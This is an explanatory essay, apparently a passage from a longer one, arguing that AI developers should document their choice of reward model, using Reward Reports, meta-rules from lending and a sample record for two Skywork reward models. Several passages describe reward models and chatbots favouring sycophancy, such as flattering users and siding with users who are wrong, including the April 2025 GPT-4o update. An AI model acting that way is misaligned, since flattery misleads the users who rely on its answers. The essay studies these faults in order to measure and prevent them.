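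Black and colleagues' main example is lending, where the case for an explanation is stronger than it is for chatbots. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. A slightly too agreeable chatbot rarely does such clear harm to one identifiable person, and its users can switch to another. Switching helps less if several developers use the same reward model, because their chatbots may share its faults. Black and colleagues describe a similar risk in lending, where an applicant whom one lender rejects will do no better elsewhere if every lender uses the same model.

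Research on base models also supports documenting the choice. Christian and colleagues conclude that an open-source developer's choice of base model involves values as well as performance. The differences they found between Llama and Gemma are consistent enough for a developer to foresee. But their conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the experiments mostly scored one-word answers and did not train a policy.

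Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that people inside and outside AI companies test finished language models heavily but hardly examine reward models. They said developers assume, among other things, that a reward model contains only the preferences in its training data, which Christian and colleagues have since shown isn't always true. Lambert and colleagues wanted developers to specify what a reward model should and shouldn't encode, and to tell users which preferences they intended it to have. They accepted that this might lower performance in the short term.

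The same three researchers had already helped to design a format for such documents, called a Reward Report. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue that for many systems, choosing what to optimise amounts to "a political decision", because it can create risks for different groups of people. A Reward Report's six parts cover the system's basic details, the goal of the optimisation, the people and institutions it affects, the technical implementation, the tests and the plans for maintenance.

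The last part includes a changelog, where designers record each update and what prompted it. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the key difference from other documents, such as the model card, a short standard description of a finished model. They also note that model cards leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would challenge their assumptions.

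### Testing the finished chatbot instead

Users talk to the chatbot, not the reward model, so a developer could reasonably put all its effort into testing the chatbot. If the chatbot isn't sycophantic, it hardly matters what the reward model preferred. Lambert and colleagues say developers in the field usually reason this way, considering a reward model good if it works well for the downstream task. The evidence partly supports the objection, because tests of a reward model can mislead. For example, best-of-N sampling gave a misleading picture of how training would affect Claude 2's mistakes about poems.

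However, tests of a chatbot reveal only the faults that someone thought to look for. OpenAI's checks before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 didn't include a test for sycophancy. A record of the reward could also have left out sycophancy, but writing it would have given staff another chance to notice the problem. Someone who asks what a reward based on thumbs-up ratings is likely to favour will think of flattery fairly quickly.

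A developer may also use the same reward model to train its next chatbot. Lambert and colleagues point out that outsiders can look for faults in a closed chatbot by talking to it, but can't do this with a private reward model. Scoring a fixed set of answers takes much less computing power than training a policy, so a developer can find some problems before paying for the training run. For example, Gaebler and colleagues saw from the fitted weights that Gemma's version of their reward favoured sycophancy.

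The two kinds of testing work best together. A developer who can do only one should test the chatbot, because only that gives direct evidence of what users will encounter.

### A reward model is only one of many choices

The reward model's effect depends on the base policy, the fine-tuning examples and the algorithm. Fein and colleagues caution that the base policy, the algorithm and the sampling method may also play a significant role in spreading biases. A reader who saw only the reward model's scores might blame the reward model for behaviour that had another cause.

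This is a good reason to put the choice of reward model into a wider record, but not to leave it out. Under the Reward Report template, which covers the whole system, designers should, where possible, compare the system's behaviour with what other specifications would have produced. For a language model, this would mean training the same policy again with the runner-up reward model. That may cost too much at full size. A short run on a smaller policy would be cheaper, though the result might not hold for the larger one.

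One could also argue that modern training involves no single choice to record. OpenAI combines several reward signals, DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers, and DPO uses no separate reward model. The Reward Report template already covers the first case by requiring designers to say whether they combined several terms into one reward and how they decided on the scaling.

The weights matter as much as the list of signals, as the earlier thumbs-up example showed. But a weight's effect depends on how much the scores it multiplies vary between answers to the same prompt. Suppose one signal has a weight of 0.7 and its scores have a standard deviation of 1, while another has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 4. The second has more influence on which answer scores highest, since 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A useful record would therefore give each signal's weight multiplied by its standard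 deviation.

A judge that changes during training is harder to document. The developer could save copies at regular intervals and run the same tests on each, as Christian and colleagues did while training their reward models. Lambert and colleagues warn that DPO, which removes the separate reward model, makes the values in training harder to see and that auditors will need different methods. Auditors could test the implicit reward, as RewardBench does.

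### Scores that change with the wording

A record could give a false impression of precision. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether language models' preferences are stable, and cite doubts from Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Ghazaryan and Dönmez found similar problems in reward models when they added an instruction to their prompts.

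Christian and colleagues answer that their results held up when they reworded their two questions. A better response is to test every candidate with several wordings and compare the results one wording at a time. Suppose reward model A scores refusal above compliance on 30%, 38% and 45% of harmless requests under three wordings, and reward model B does so on 36%, 44% and 51%. The two ranges overlap, but B's figure is six points higher under every wording, so the difference looks real. If A were higher under some wordings and B under others, whoever documents the choice should record that they found no reliable difference.

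The developer should also choose the wordings before seeing any scores, or publish the results for all of them. Otherwise it could report only the wording that makes its preferred candidate look best.

### Secrecy and exploitation

A developer might object that publishing a reward model's weaknesses would help others exploit them. Publication would make little difference to the policy being trained, which finds weaknesses by trial and error. A later model could perhaps learn about a published rubric from its pretraining data, but it would learn much less from the percentages in a record than from the rubric itself.

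Releasing the reward model is riskier, because anyone could then search for harmful text that it scores highly. Lambert and colleagues recommend that developers themselves search for strings with unexpectedly high or low scores and compare the scores of potentially harmful and neutral texts. Developers could then publish a summary of the results without releasing the model.

The objection about trade secrets is stronger for the preference data or the exact weights of a combined reward, because competitors could copy them. As a compromise, a developer could publish the test scores and the reason for its choice, and give the confidential details to a regulator or an outside evaluator. The public would then have to trust the regulator or evaluator to check what was published against those details.

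### Forms that don't change decisions

A developer could also make its decision first and fill in the form afterwards. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and some of its testers felt that the model was slightly off.

Black and colleagues warn that someone who wants a particular outcome can search among equally accurate models for one that produces it by a method that looks harmless. Similarly, a developer who wants an agreeable chatbot could pick an agreeable reward model and then look for tests it does well on.

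As a safeguard, Black and colleagues propose a "meta-rule", a set of criteria that a model must meet in addition to being accurate. In their lending example, a model must be more than 95% accurate, use only information about recent banking activity, and, in every demographic group, be about equally good at identifying people who will repay. The developer must justify each criterion in writing. It must also record the limits on its search for a model, such as money, staff and data, so that others can judge whether it looked hard enough.

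For a chatbot, a meta-rule might say that a reward model must score at least 80% on REWARDBENCH 2, rate agreement above correction less than 30% of the time when the user is wrong, and rate helping above refusing on at least 95% of harmless requests. These criteria describe outcomes. A rule that only required the developer to filter flattery out of the preference data would be weaker, because the reward model could still favour flattery.

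Legal scholars have proposed something similar for discrimination cases. Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should require a company to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before it uses one with discriminatory effects. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe four limits of such a search in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*.

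Extra criteria may also leave several candidates. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a study by Ganesh which found that adding criteria doesn't remove multiplicity in deep learning models. Black and colleagues suggest combining the remaining models or openly picking one at random. For reward models, combining them would mean using an ensemble like the ones Eisenstein and colleagues built, which can average out the quirks of individual models but not the quirks they share. A random choice would be easy to defend if the differences between the remaining models were small.

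It isn't clear that documenting the choice would lead to better decisions. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that having many equally good models may not bring the promised benefits, such as fairer decisions. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, on an example Reward Report. The report raised questions such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. But Gilbert and colleagues present it as an illustration of the format and don't measure whether writing it changed anything.

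A record is more likely to affect a decision if failing a criterion blocks the release, or at least requires a named person to approve an exception. Even a record that doesn't affect the decision would help investigators later. For example, OpenAI's posts about the GPT-4o update lack a measurement of sycophancy, which a before-and-after comparison would have supplied.

### What a useful record would hold

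The experiments with reward models suggest not only which traits to measure but also how to report them:

- The candidates the developer considered, including those it rejected, with the exact version of each and any corrections applied to it.
- Each candidate's base model and preference data, and who or what labelled the data.
- Refusals, with separate results for harmful, harmless and borderline requests, because a single safety average can hide opposite tendencies.
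- Sycophancy, both when the user is wrong and when the user is right, since a reward model that never favours agreement is also faulty.
- Length, measured by whether a long correct answer still beats a short wrong one.
- Political pairs, given as the share of pairs in which the left-leaning statement scores higher, with results for each topic.
- The criteria, the date on which the developer set them, and the reason for the final choice.
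- The policy's results on the same traits before and after training, ideally alongside those of a policy trained with the runner-up.

Shares of comparisons are better to report than average scores, because reward models use different ranges. The developer should also say what would make it repeat the tests. Gilbert and colleagues call these conditions update triggers. A new reward signal or base model would be an obvious trigger.

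### A sample record for two Skywork reward models

The table shows part of such a record for Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B. The test scores come from Fein and colleagues, and the before-and-after figures come from Lamparth and colleagues' training run without a length penalty.

| | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| Preference data | 26 million Skywork pairs, labelled by people and language models | Same |
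| REWARDBENCH 2 accuracy | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| Sides with a wrong user | 31% | 24% |
| Sides with a user who is right | 89% | 96% |
| Prefers a correct solution, concise / verbose | 75% / 68% | 85% / 71% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | 27 points | 23 points |
| Correlation between preferred confidence label and accuracy | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Refusals | Blank | Blank |
| Political pairs | Blank | Blank |
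| Policy before and after training | Length 192 to 204 tokens, stated confidence 81% to 80% | Blank |

The four-point gap in benchmark accuracy is small enough to treat as a near-tie. When Fein and colleagues tested whether their corrections had harmed a reward model, they allowed a five-point margin, roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

A developer building a maths tutor might choose the Qwen-based model. They could record that it is better at recognising correct solutions and sides less often with users who are wrong, and that these advantages matter more for a tutor than four points on a general benchmark. A developer who mainly wants a chatbot's stated confidence to match its accuracy might choose the Llama-based one.

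Under the example meta-rule above, Skywork-Llama-8B would fail, because it sides with a wrong user 31% of the time and the limit is 30%. With a limit of 35%, it would pass. The date on the criteria matters because a developer who saw the scores first could set the limit to get the model it already wanted.

The statistical uncertainty in the sycophancy figures is less than one point either way, so the seven-point difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. This range doesn't account for changes in how the user phrases the suggestion.

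The exact version of the reward model also matters. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions linked to confidence labels from the activations, the correlation in the table rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen-based model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. This reversed which model had the higher correlation, so a record that named the models without specifying their versions could mislead readers.

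A developer could fill in the blank rows for refusals and political pairs without training anything, by running both reward models on existing test sets such as XSTest and TwinViews-13k. To fill in the last blank, the developer would have to do a training run with the Qwen-based reward model, using the same starting policy, prompts and settings as the run with the Llama-based one.
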